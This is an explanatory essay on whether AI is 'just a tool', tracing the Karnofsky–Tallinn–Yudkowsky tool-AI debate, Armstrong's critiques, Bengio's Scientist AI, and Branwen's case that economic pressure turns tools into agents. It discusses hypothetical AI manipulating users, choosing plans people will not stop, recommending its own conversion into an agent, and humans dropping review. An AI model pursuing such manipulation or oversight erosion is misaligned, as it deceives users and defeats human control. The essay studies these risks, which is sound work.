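# The objection that AI is just a tool that does what we tell it, and the replies to it

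## The objection and Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI

The tool objection is a common reply to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence. People who make it say that an AI system is software, and that software is a tool, which does nothing until somebody uses it and then does what that person tells it. On this view, an AI is dangerous when its users are careless or malicious, as a chainsaw is, and a machine with its own plans is science fiction.

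The framing of AI as a tool is widespread. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, complains that university policies and course handbooks mostly present AI as a tool, a tutor or a helpful assistant. Some academics defend the framing. Margaryan (2025) wrote *AI is not an agent* in reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who had told a television interviewer that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that agents act with forethought and intention and can reflect on themselves, which machines currently cannot do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related but more cautious claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict a world where people and organizations hold most of the control, and where controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

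The objection conflates two claims. One is that AI is passive, meaning it affects the world only through people, who read its output and decide what to do. The other is that AI is obedient, meaning it does what its users ask. Either claim can be true without the other. A navigation app that sends a driver to the wrong town is passive but hasn't done what the driver asked. An autopilot that holds the altitude the pilot set is obedient but not passive, because it moves the controls itself.

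Computer scientists use "agent" in a sense that requires neither forethought nor intention, so Margaryan's point about those two capacities does not settle whether AI is passive. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, in which an agent is anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. Clicking a button on a web page for a user counts as acting. In the debate over AI risk, an agent AI chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself, while a tool AI works out and displays answers or plans and leaves every action to people.

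The same model can serve as a tool or an agent. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions. In a chat window, it produces text, and nothing else happens until somebody acts on that text. Programmers can also build an agent by combining the model with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds the model information, carries out the actions it proposes and calls it again.

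### Where the proposal came from

Holden Karnofsky gave the passivity claim its most careful form, and did so before language models mattered. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, and GiveWell kept receiving requests to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the risks of AI. (The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Karnofsky was still questioning its staff about their plans in October 2013, as Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows.)

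The institute's case, as Karnofsky understood it, began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The institute thought AGI might arrive within 20 to 100 years and expected it to go on to far surpass people. The AGI would have a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome, and would try to get the highest score it could. It would be powerful enough to reshape the world to do so, and people could not stop it. Because the things people value are a tiny part of everything a system could aim at, a utility function written without great care would lead to catastrophe. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" utility functions before anyone built an AGI. Karnofsky asked why an AGI should have a utility function at all.

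The question came up in a phone call on 10 May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky said that if programmers can get a computer to calculate how the world will respond to different actions, they can get it to report the results instead of acting on them. He developed the idea over about six weeks in emails with Tallinn, which the two later agreed to publish (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He first compared prediction to arithmetic, where computers overtook people very quickly by running procedures that people already understood, without having to rewrite their own code. He then described a two-line program, with one line to compute a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action and the other to print it. Later he compared the idea to Google Maps, and he and Tallinn were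 soon writing "GMAGI" for short.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Karnofsky with introducing the idea in this exchange, but it had appeared earlier in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. One reader, Denis Bider, proposed keeping the part of intelligence that computes and removing whatever has motivations, and called the result a tool. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, described a system that absorbs data into one huge probability distribution and halts, after which people could query the distribution. He likened it to a very fancy file-compression program. Karnofsky knew these comments and thought the institute had not resolved the matter.

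### Report or execute

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky set out the full argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long post on the forum LessWrong. His central example is Google Maps, which scores several possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings to get a different route, print the route or send it to a friend, but the software does not drive the car.

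Karnofsky generalized this into two sets of instructions that share their first step, which is to calculate which action would make some parameter highest, given a fixed set of data. In a tool, the program then displays that action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. In an agent, the program carries the action out. The program that Karnofsky had emailed to Tallinn a year earlier spells out the tool version. Simplified, it runs:

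```
score_rule = work_out_what_user_wants(request)
best_score = none
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = score_rule(outcome)
    if best_score is none or score > best_score:
        best_score  = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Suppose a driver asks for the fastest of three routes to the airport. The program scores each route by the negative of its predicted travel time, so shorter trips score higher. It predicts 35 minutes for the first route and stores it, replaces it with the second at 32 minutes, and keeps the second after predicting 41 minutes for the third. The last line of the program then displays the 32-minute route with the other two below it. The driver may know that this route passes a school at closing time and choose the 35-minute one instead. A programmer with a self-driving car could turn the program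 into an agent by changing only the last line, to `execute(best_action)`, and the car would set off on the 32-minute route.

Karnofsky wanted the program's opening function to understand a request about as well as a person would. The data and the list of actions stay fixed while the program runs. The report breaks the plan into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions, so that the user can examine it. Only `predict` has to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and Karnofsky pictured it as the human way of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware. Tallinn replied that `predict` was the function to worry about.

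Karnofsky held that nearly all existing software allows the swap in the last line. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each. The argument works only if programmers can separate the calculating step from the acting step. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always works this way, by considering possible actions and scoring them before executing any.

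Language models meet the condition only in part. People can still withhold the action, since the model produces text and the scaffold carries out any actions. But engineers do not write a neural network's internals as a loop over scored options, so people do not get the readable list of options and scores that Karnofsky was counting on.

### Why a tool would have no reason to deceive

Karnofsky's case for the safety of tools rests largely on the reporting step. An agent that maximizes a score has a reason to mislead people whenever doing so would raise the score. Google Maps has no such reason, because it doesn't choose all its actions to maximize a single quantity. Karnofsky granted that one can fit a utility function to its behavior after the fact, but one can do that for any set of actions. A tool can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect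 it to deceive people as well. Describing such a program as wanting something would be a category error.

Karnofsky's proposal works only if the program does not choose its words for their effect on the reader. He made this requirement explicit in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He described a tool whose display and answers to users' questions both come from fixed procedures that are not driven by a utility function. Yudkowsky doubted that such procedures could explain a superhuman plan to people.

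Having no goal of its own also separates tool AI from oracle AI, an older idea that readers often confuse with it. An oracle AI only answers questions, but its proponents and critics usually imagine it with a goal. In one version, the system has dangerous goals, and people keep it in a box while extracting answers from it. In another, designers give it a utility function that makes it want to answer helpfully, which Karnofsky thought would be roughly as hard as making an AGI Friendly. Branwen notes that an oracle with the goal of answering well might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions. Karnofsky's tool is not in a box, and it is neither Friendly nor unfriendly because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

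### Tools as the default picture of AGI

Karnofsky argued that a tool should be the default expectation for AGI, not just a possibility. Practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, and such software kept overtaking people in new domains, so he thought the institute had to explain why AGI would be different. He granted that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding it, but said that most of those routes would also leave no way to install a Friendly utility function. He added that a tool AGI could help its makers study Friendliness and test a proposed utility function before anyone put it in an agent.

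Tallinn did not dispute that such a machine was possible, but doubted that everything Karnofsky's position required would hold at once. Tallinn restated the position as three claims: the first AGI will be a planning tool, it will have no side effects, and nobody will use it to create an AGI of another kind. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but that it captured the main intuitions. Tallinn put the probability that all three claims were true below 10 percent based on their number alone, and probably below 1 percent after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky had moved away from the argument by 2016.

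### Replies that Karnofsky expected

Conversations with the institute's supporters had taught Karnofsky to expect three replies, and the post answers each.

**Self-improvement.** Many supporters thought that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. Tallinn argued that any AGI would arrive at reprogramming itself as an instrumental goal, one that helps with many other goals. Karnofsky disagreed with the supporters on both points. He argued that people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or up to a set level of intelligence, and get a better tool. He also thought that a program able to improve its own general intelligence would probably already be a powerful AGI, useful as a tool before it rewrote any of its code.

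In the emails Karnofsky also appealed to history. He argued that trial and error might produce a superhuman chess player, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but that nobody can simulate the whole world. Even in chess, he added, people had written the winning algorithms themselves. That evidence weakened in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn reward. Karnofsky's point about simulating the world does not depend on the chess evidence.

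A system may need more data to score options well, and gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given. It might have a short list of safe actions for getting more, such as querying a search engine, and otherwise it would tell people what data to collect and why. At first, a person would have to approve each action before it happened. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once those proved reliable.

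The comment to Yudkowsky describes the same progression for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. People would have a program compute AIXI's plan and print it, question the program about the consequences, and adjust it until the plan no longer looked destructive. They would then carry out the plan by other means. They might automate more only after many such rounds. Karnofsky thus proposed tool mode as a way to approach a safe agent by experiment, not as a permanent limit on AI. Each step toward automation, however, removes some of the human review that made the tool safe.

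Some of the people Karnofsky talked to said that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone who released an untested AGI for that reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He said the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching such systems. In the emails, he added that a greedy owner of a planning tool would do better to ask it for superweapons than to let it act on its own, though Tallinn pointed out that making the tool act would take very little code.

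This is a good answer to the institute, because reckless people would not use its theory anyway. But it is a weak defense of the claim that AI is passive, because it doesn't rule out people building agents.

### How dangerous Karnofsky thought agents were

In the post, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an agent AGI, had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and had had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. Even then, Karnofsky put the chance that switching it on would be disastrous at more than 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and here the outcome would depend on a single untested theory. Karnofsky thought tools could do harm too, and wrote in one of the emails to Tallinn that a planning AGI would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever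 that user wanted.

Karnofsky advised building tool AI because he thought the alternative would probably be catastrophic. People who now call AI "just a tool" often mean something else. Margaryan, for instance, counts fears of superintelligence as part of a mistaken way of thinking about what AI is.

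## Whether a system that only gives advice is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Much of the reply defends the Singularity Institute with arguments that could be true even if tool AI were the safest design available. Yudkowsky argued that building a safe planning tool would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, and that the world needs full-time specialists who can judge such designs. He added that the institute had not been negligent in passing over tool AI, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other prominent AI researchers had not seen it as the obvious solution either.

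On safety, Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky's short program relies on four components: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching for plans and explaining the result. He called these components "magical", by which he meant that nobody had yet explained how they work.

### The four unexplained parts

A request leaves out most of what the person making it cares about. In the comments under the reply, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A tool that describes the effects of each plan has to take into account that the collection matters. A tool that didn't might also suggest a way to free up computer storage without mentioning that it would overwrite everyone's music. Listing every effect wouldn't solve the problem, because any action has far more effects than a person could read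 about. The tool therefore needs a good model of what people value to choose which effects to mention.

In a 2011 discussion with Tallinn, Karnofsky thought that the difficulty of stating wishes precisely was a problem for machines that bring about outcomes, but not for machines that only report. A user who dislikes a suggested route can add a constraint and ask again, which works as long as the user can see what is wrong with the route.

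Karnofsky had pictured prediction as the human method running on better hardware. Yudkowsky replied that people don't solve their hardest problems with the brain's built-in method alone. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

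Tallinn had a different worry about prediction. Computing an answer uses resources, and he asked what would stop a powerful oracle from causing harmful side effects while it worked on an extremely hard mathematical question. Karnofsky's program has no step for acquiring more hardware, so the worry applies mainly to a system that writes and runs new code. But Yudkowsky thought a superhuman planner would have to do this.

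Karnofsky's program scores every possible action, but a general planner would have too many plans to score. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 choices at each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Practical planners therefore take shortcuts, and their answers depend partly on which shortcuts the programmers chose.

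Yudkowsky's example was weighted A* search, a standard method for finding routes. The program keeps a list of partly built routes and always extends the one with the lowest score:

```
score = time so far + w × estimated time remaining
```

If *w* is 1 and the estimates are never too high, the program returns the fastest route. Programmers raise *w* to get an answer sooner, because the program then favors routes that already seem close to the destination, but the route it returns may take up to *w* times as long as the fastest one. With a weight of 1.5 and a best route of 30 minutes, the program may return a route that takes up to 45 minutes.

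Suppose one road reaches a bridge after 10 minutes, with 20 minutes left to drive, and the program estimates those 20 minutes correctly. Another road reaches a tunnel after 25 minutes, with 10 minutes left, which the program underestimates as 6. With a weight of 1, the bridge scores 30 and the tunnel 31, so the program follows the bridge road and returns the 30-minute route. With a weight of 1.5, the bridge scores 40 and the tunnel 34, so the program follows the tunnel road and reaches the destination at 35 minutes. Since 35 is lower than the bridge's score of 40, the program stops there and never finishes the faster route.

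An AI system asked to recommend a plan for a national vaccination campaign might find any of a thousand plans that score well enough, and those plans could differ in ways the score doesn't measure. The search method then determines which plan the user sees. The user can compare it with the alternatives the system shows, but those come from the same search.

The last component has to explain the plan to a person. Yudkowsky pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The full explanation for one of its moves is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning tool might likewise recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people could not confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

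Designers could respond by requiring explanations that people understand, but the program then needs a standard for choosing among possible explanations. Yudkowsky described how several standards fail:

- If designers score reports for accuracy, a harmful report can win by coming true. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct at no cost.
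- If they score reports by how good the outcome is, a false report wins whenever a deceived user would do something that the program rates more highly.
- If they score reports by how happy the user is, the best report may be one that persuades the user to take drugs.

Karnofsky wanted to avoid such standards by having a fixed procedure write the report, and if that procedure works, these examples don't count against it. They show what designers risk if they find fixed procedures too crude to explain a superhuman plan and replace them with something that optimizes.

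People can sometimes test a system's advice without knowing the reasons for it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a program that classifies chemical structures as likely or unlikely drugs, and doctors who then run medical trials on the candidates. The trials test a drug even if nobody understands why the program picked it. People can't test a plan this way if they can carry it out only once.

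### Forecasts that make themselves true

The patient's case is an example of a self-fulfilling forecast, which is accurate because it changed what people did. Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5 percent, depositors carry on as before and the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 99 percent would also be accurate, because depositors who read it would rush to withdraw their money, raising the bank's chance of failing to 99 percent.

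A common way to grade forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099 |

The forecast that ruins the bank has about a fifth of the error, because near-certain events are easier to predict. Developers who kept whichever system's published forecasts proved most accurate would therefore favor one that causes bank runs, even if nobody intended it. The danger depends on how the developers build and select the system. A program that estimates the chance of failure from past data, without accounting for its own influence on depositors, would publish 5 percent.

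### Plans that people would not want to stop

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found a similar effect in planning. In his *Tools versus agents* (2012), a superintelligent AI produces a plan that begins by killing three people, one after another. An agent could start carrying out the plan itself, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the first deaths at the latest, so the plan would fail and score badly. The plans that score well are those that people, once they had started, would not want to stop until it was too late. Armstrong concluded that users would in effect be asking for plans that are seductive to the human race.

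He saw the same pressure toward plans that give the AI a larger role. A superintelligent system is one of the most useful resources its users have, so many high-scoring plans would involve building another AI, removing the tool's restrictions or asking it for more advice. This can happen even if the tool has no preferences of its own.

Users would depend on the summaries to spot such plans, and Armstrong thought writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem. If designers ask for summaries that people in the future would approve of, one high-scoring plan is to change those people's minds. Users also can't pick the best criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than an agent and preferred to study oracles.

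The argument depends on what the score measures. Armstrong's program scores each plan by what would happen after people saw it, including whether they would go along with it. A program could instead score each plan as if somebody were certain to carry it out in full. The murderous plan might then appear on the list, where people could reject it, and the program would no longer select plans for their appeal. But it would also recommend many plans that nobody would finish. Adding people's likely reactions to the score would fix that, but it would also bring back Armstrong's problem.

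### Karnofsky's defense of interfaces

Karnofsky replied in the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that ordinary software had already overcome problems like these. He could not have understood a dump of Google Maps's calculations, but the route map let him understand its prediction and much of the reasoning behind it. He said developers had consistently built such interfaces, tried their programs and improved them, and had rarely tried to prove a program safe before running it. He asked why they should work differently with AGI.

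Karnofsky had offered a tool version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as a test case. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI is a poor basis for such a tool. It predicts its sensory inputs by combining a vast range of programs, which may represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in a way no person would recognize. Its plan is only a sequence of output signals. Its goal also covers only its inputs, so nobody can ask it to improve anything in the outside world. Karnofsky said he had chosen AIXI for its precision, not as a promising design, and Yudkowsky agreed that other systems need not share its faults.

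They then disagreed about the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict how customers would rate films. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could work out why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for doing this and had used them to refine the entry. Neither gave evidence. Yudkowsky did not rule out an understandable planner. He planned to keep parts of an AI readable to its programmers, and expected this to account for perhaps 30 percent of the total difficulty.

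Other readers complained that Yudkowsky had criticized only the most powerful kind of tool. One pointed out that Google Maps does no original computer science and manipulates nobody. The complaint is fair in that Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to fear route planners or spam filters. But it is less help in defending Karnofsky's proposal, because he had suggested tool AI as a form that AGI could take.

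### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, announced that he now advocated work on AI risk, after earlier doubting its value. He gave his reasons in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew a strong argument against it, and the distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at that argument.

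Karnofsky met more AI researchers after moving to San Francisco in 2013, and found that most had no particular reason for dismissing the risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the subject wide attention, and Karnofsky did not see any AI researchers answer it with the tool argument. This made him less confident that the distinction mattered at all. His experience is good evidence that he had misread the experts' silence, but weak evidence about whether tools are safe, because people who had not thought about the danger had little reason to think about a remedy.

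Karnofsky's technical reasons bear more directly on the proposal. In deep learning, engineers train large neural networks instead of writing out the rules, which seemed to make readable algorithms extremely hard to achieve. Reinforcement learning looked as if it might produce an effective agent much more easily than an effective tool. He had recognized both possibilities earlier but thought them unlikely.

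He wrote that the tool approach still had potential, though he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. His revision concerns whether people can build a readable, goal-free planner. He did not concede that such a planner would deceive or manipulate anyone.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since revived the idea of an adviser without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. One component, the world model, would generate theories that explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a new drug a 40 percent chance of causing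 serious harm while the other gives it none. The system should report 20 percent, whereas ordinary training may settle on the theory that predicts no harm.

Several features are meant to keep the system from steering events. It trains on a fixed set of data, so the consequences of publishing an answer never affect its training. It treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as a possible cause of it, which is meant to make it explain what people write instead of imitating them. It keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. In the bank illustration, the answer to that question is 5 percent, regardless of what effect a published forecast might have.

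Such hypothetical questions have a weakness when the imagined situation flatly contradicts the data. The system gives that situation a probability of zero, so calculating a conditional probability requires dividing by zero, and any answer fits the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues think this freedom could allow hidden influence. They suggest having a second copy of the system check whether releasing an answer would do harm.

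Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned part of the design into a formal argument. They require that training never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They then reason that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. Their main theorem has the form:

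```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

Before any training, the researchers group the possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but support the claim that *C* and *R* are small with arguments about how training works, not with measurements.

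As of July 2026, the work had produced a design and a theorem, but no one had built the full system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that sorts raw text into facts and claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The 2025 proposal noted that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for fairly small networks.

The design handles self-fulfilling forecasts better than it handles Yudkowsky's other problems. In the 2026 version, the predictor can compute what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and ordinary code then chooses among the self-consistent ones by rules that people can inspect. Somebody still has to write a rule that selects 5 percent over 99 percent. That is easy when the forecast concerns a bank, but for a policy with many winners and losers, whoever writes the rule has to judge which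 outcomes are better.

When a request is ambiguous, Scientist AI would consider many interpretations and reject any action that looks dangerous under a sufficiently plausible one. This protects people only if a correct interpretation is among those it considers. The system largely avoids searching for plans because it estimates probabilities instead of recommending actions. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking it for action plans could bring back the dangers the design is meant to avoid, since picking plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximizing a reward. The system must still search for theories, and they offer no guarantee that it will find the best ones.

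The problem of explaining the system's answers is only partly solved. The system would state the intermediate claims behind an answer and give each a probability, and training would penalize claims that don't fit together. A user could ask further questions about any step. But the 2026 paper concedes that a network might hold information it cannot express in such statements. The paper argues that its safety bound still applies, because using this information to cause harm would require the same rare, coordinated errors.

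### Misuse of a working tool

Whoever controlled a tool that solved all these problems could still misuse it. In their 2011 emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a planning AGI would be unsafe for this reason. Karnofsky worried less about the machine pursuing a strange goal than about a person using it to take control of the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let others impose checks. But he expected that the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win, since it could quickly design superweapons.

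Tallinn added that the danger could come from carelessness as well as malice, because a bug or an ambiguous question could cause a catastrophe the user never wanted. He also argued that a very short program could turn the tool into an agent. His example was a loop that keeps asking the tool which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same conversion for Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out each answer and feed the results back in. Users could also ask for help with bioweapons or election propaganda without building an agent. The researchers propose that another copy of the system screen questions and answers, and block those whose estimated risk is too high. That would restrain a customer who reaches the system through a company's website, but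 not a government or company that controls the system and can switch the screening off. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for legislation and international treaties. The 2026 theorem does not cover deliberate misuse.

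## Why tools are turned into agents

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn called the short loop that turns a planning tool into an agent a "master" program. It needs only three lines to ask for an action, carry it out and ask again:

```
while not reached(goal):
    action  = tool(goal, history)
    history = history + [action, execute(action)]
```

If `report` were replaced with `execute` in Karnofsky's program, the program would carry out one plan. The master program also records the result of each action, so the tool can take it into account in its next answer. The tool itself is unchanged and still only answers questions.

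Scaffolds around language models work in the same way. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix software that fails a test. The model proposes running the test, and the scaffold runs it and adds the error message to the history. The model then proposes an edit, the scaffold makes it, and the loop continues until the software passes. The programmer can put a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action, by adding a line before `execute` that requests approval, and can later remove that line just as easily.

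Karnofsky granted that turning a tool into an agent was probably trivial, but he didn't expect people to want to do it. He wrote that connecting a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, and that people let software act only when they are very confident that it is safe. Tallinn expected competition to weaken this caution, because if several groups had planning AGIs, each would want to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, since he expected the first reckless owner to win before any long contest began.

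Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, added that a planning tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. The tool is one of its user's most useful resources, so for many goals the highest-scoring plan could be to convert it. One reader objected that a tool told to do a task and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest building such an agent and then stop. He was confident of this only in a toy example, and said that how far it applied to real systems was an open question.

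AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out in *AI may pursue goals* that people keep building software to run planning tools in a loop, so better planning tools lead to better agents. Some people will build agents just to see what happens, even if most AI systems stay passive.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to replace tools. The economic reason is that people usually want a result, and advice is only a step toward it. A driver wants to reach the destination, but even with good directions still has to drive there. As the tool gets faster, the person's part of the work takes up a larger share of the total time.

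Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the size of this effect:

```
overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)
```

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the step being improved, and *s* is how many times faster that step becomes. Suppose an AI system takes 5 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 5 minutes to review it, so *p* is 0.5. If engineers make the AI 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, and even an instant AI could only raise it to 2 because the review would still take 5 minutes.

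| AI's time per decision | Total with review | Total without review | Speedup from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 times |
| 3 seconds | 5 minutes 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 101 times |

As the AI improves, keeping a human reviewer therefore becomes a greater disadvantage. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second and can't wait for people to approve trades. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, one such firm, more than $400 million in under an hour.

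Amdahl's law describes how long one decision takes. A company can review many decisions at once by hiring more people, or check only a sample. It also has to weigh the cost of review against the losses that review prevents. Suppose each review costs $5 of a person's time, the AI makes a $1,000 mistake in one case out of 100, and reviewers catch half the mistakes. Review then prevents an average of $5 in losses per case, which just covers its cost. If the AI improves to one mistake in 1,000 cases, review prevents only 50 cents in losses per case. But if each of those mistakes costs $1 million, review prevents $500 in losses per case, far more than the $5 it costs.

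A company that thinks this way will drop review first where mistakes do little harm. It will also drop review where mistakes do serious harm to other people, unless the law makes the company pay for that harm.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes. Branwen describes this in "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, people increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Such a decline is easy to notice in chess because every game has a clear result, but a hospital or a bank could take much longer to find out whether its reviewers still help.

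Branwen also questions whether Google Maps is a good example of a tool. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic it then measures, and Branwen assumes that Google constantly tests variations of the app on users to increase its use. The company and its software together may therefore act like an agent that seeks more users. That is a fair point about the business, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's narrower claim, because the program ranks the routes and a person still does the driving.

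YouTube is a clearer case. It once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, and then adopted a system trained by reinforcement learning. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still choose what to watch, but the new system selects recommendations partly for their effect on what viewers do later.

### Choosing what to learn from

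Branwen's technical reason is that a system learns better if it can choose what to compute and which data to seek. He cites a result about finding a threshold. Suppose researchers want to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. If they test doses at random, they need about 1,000 tests to find the threshold to within 0.001, because 1,000 random doses lie about 0.001 apart on average.

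If they choose each dose in light of the earlier results, they need about 10 tests. They test 0.5 first. If it is toxic, the threshold is lower, so they test 0.25, and if that is safe, they test 0.375. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after 10 tests the range is 1/1,024 of the scale. In general, random testing needs about 1/ε tests to reach an error of ε, while chosen tests need about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε). Reaching an error of one in a million takes about a million random tests or about 20 chosen ones. The example assumes that every test is accurate and that there is a single clean threshold. With noisier results or more complicated patterns, the advantage can be much smaller.

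The dose example doesn't require an AI that acts on its own. Karnofsky's tool could name the next dose to test, and researchers could decide whether to test it. Branwen also counts many choices inside a neural network as actions, such as giving more weight to some parts of the input than to others. These choices make the network better at its task, but people can still take every action in the outside world.

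Having a person approve each action becomes impractical when learning takes millions of trials. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, making far too many moves for anyone to approve each one. It improved partly because it explored positions that appear nowhere in the human records. But these moves were only in a simulated game, and the finished program could display its preferred move to a human player. AlphaGo is good evidence that developers get more capable systems by letting them act during training, but developers can decide separately whether to let the trained system act in the world.

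Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except communicating. Where other actions don't help, it matches the tool, and where they do help, it beats the tool. Mathematically, the highest score in a set can't fall when more options join the set:

```
best score (tool's options + further actions) ≥ best score (tool's options)
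```

Branwen explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain from acting, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. A real agent may meet neither condition, so a particular agent can do worse than a particular tool.

Another problem is that the inequality concerns only the score. If a manager asks for fewer unanswered emails, a tool can draft replies, but an agent can also delete the emails, which gives it the better score and leaves the manager worse off. The proof therefore gives developers a reason to expect higher scores from agents, but users have reason to prefer agents only if the score captures what they care about.

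### Replies to the case for agents

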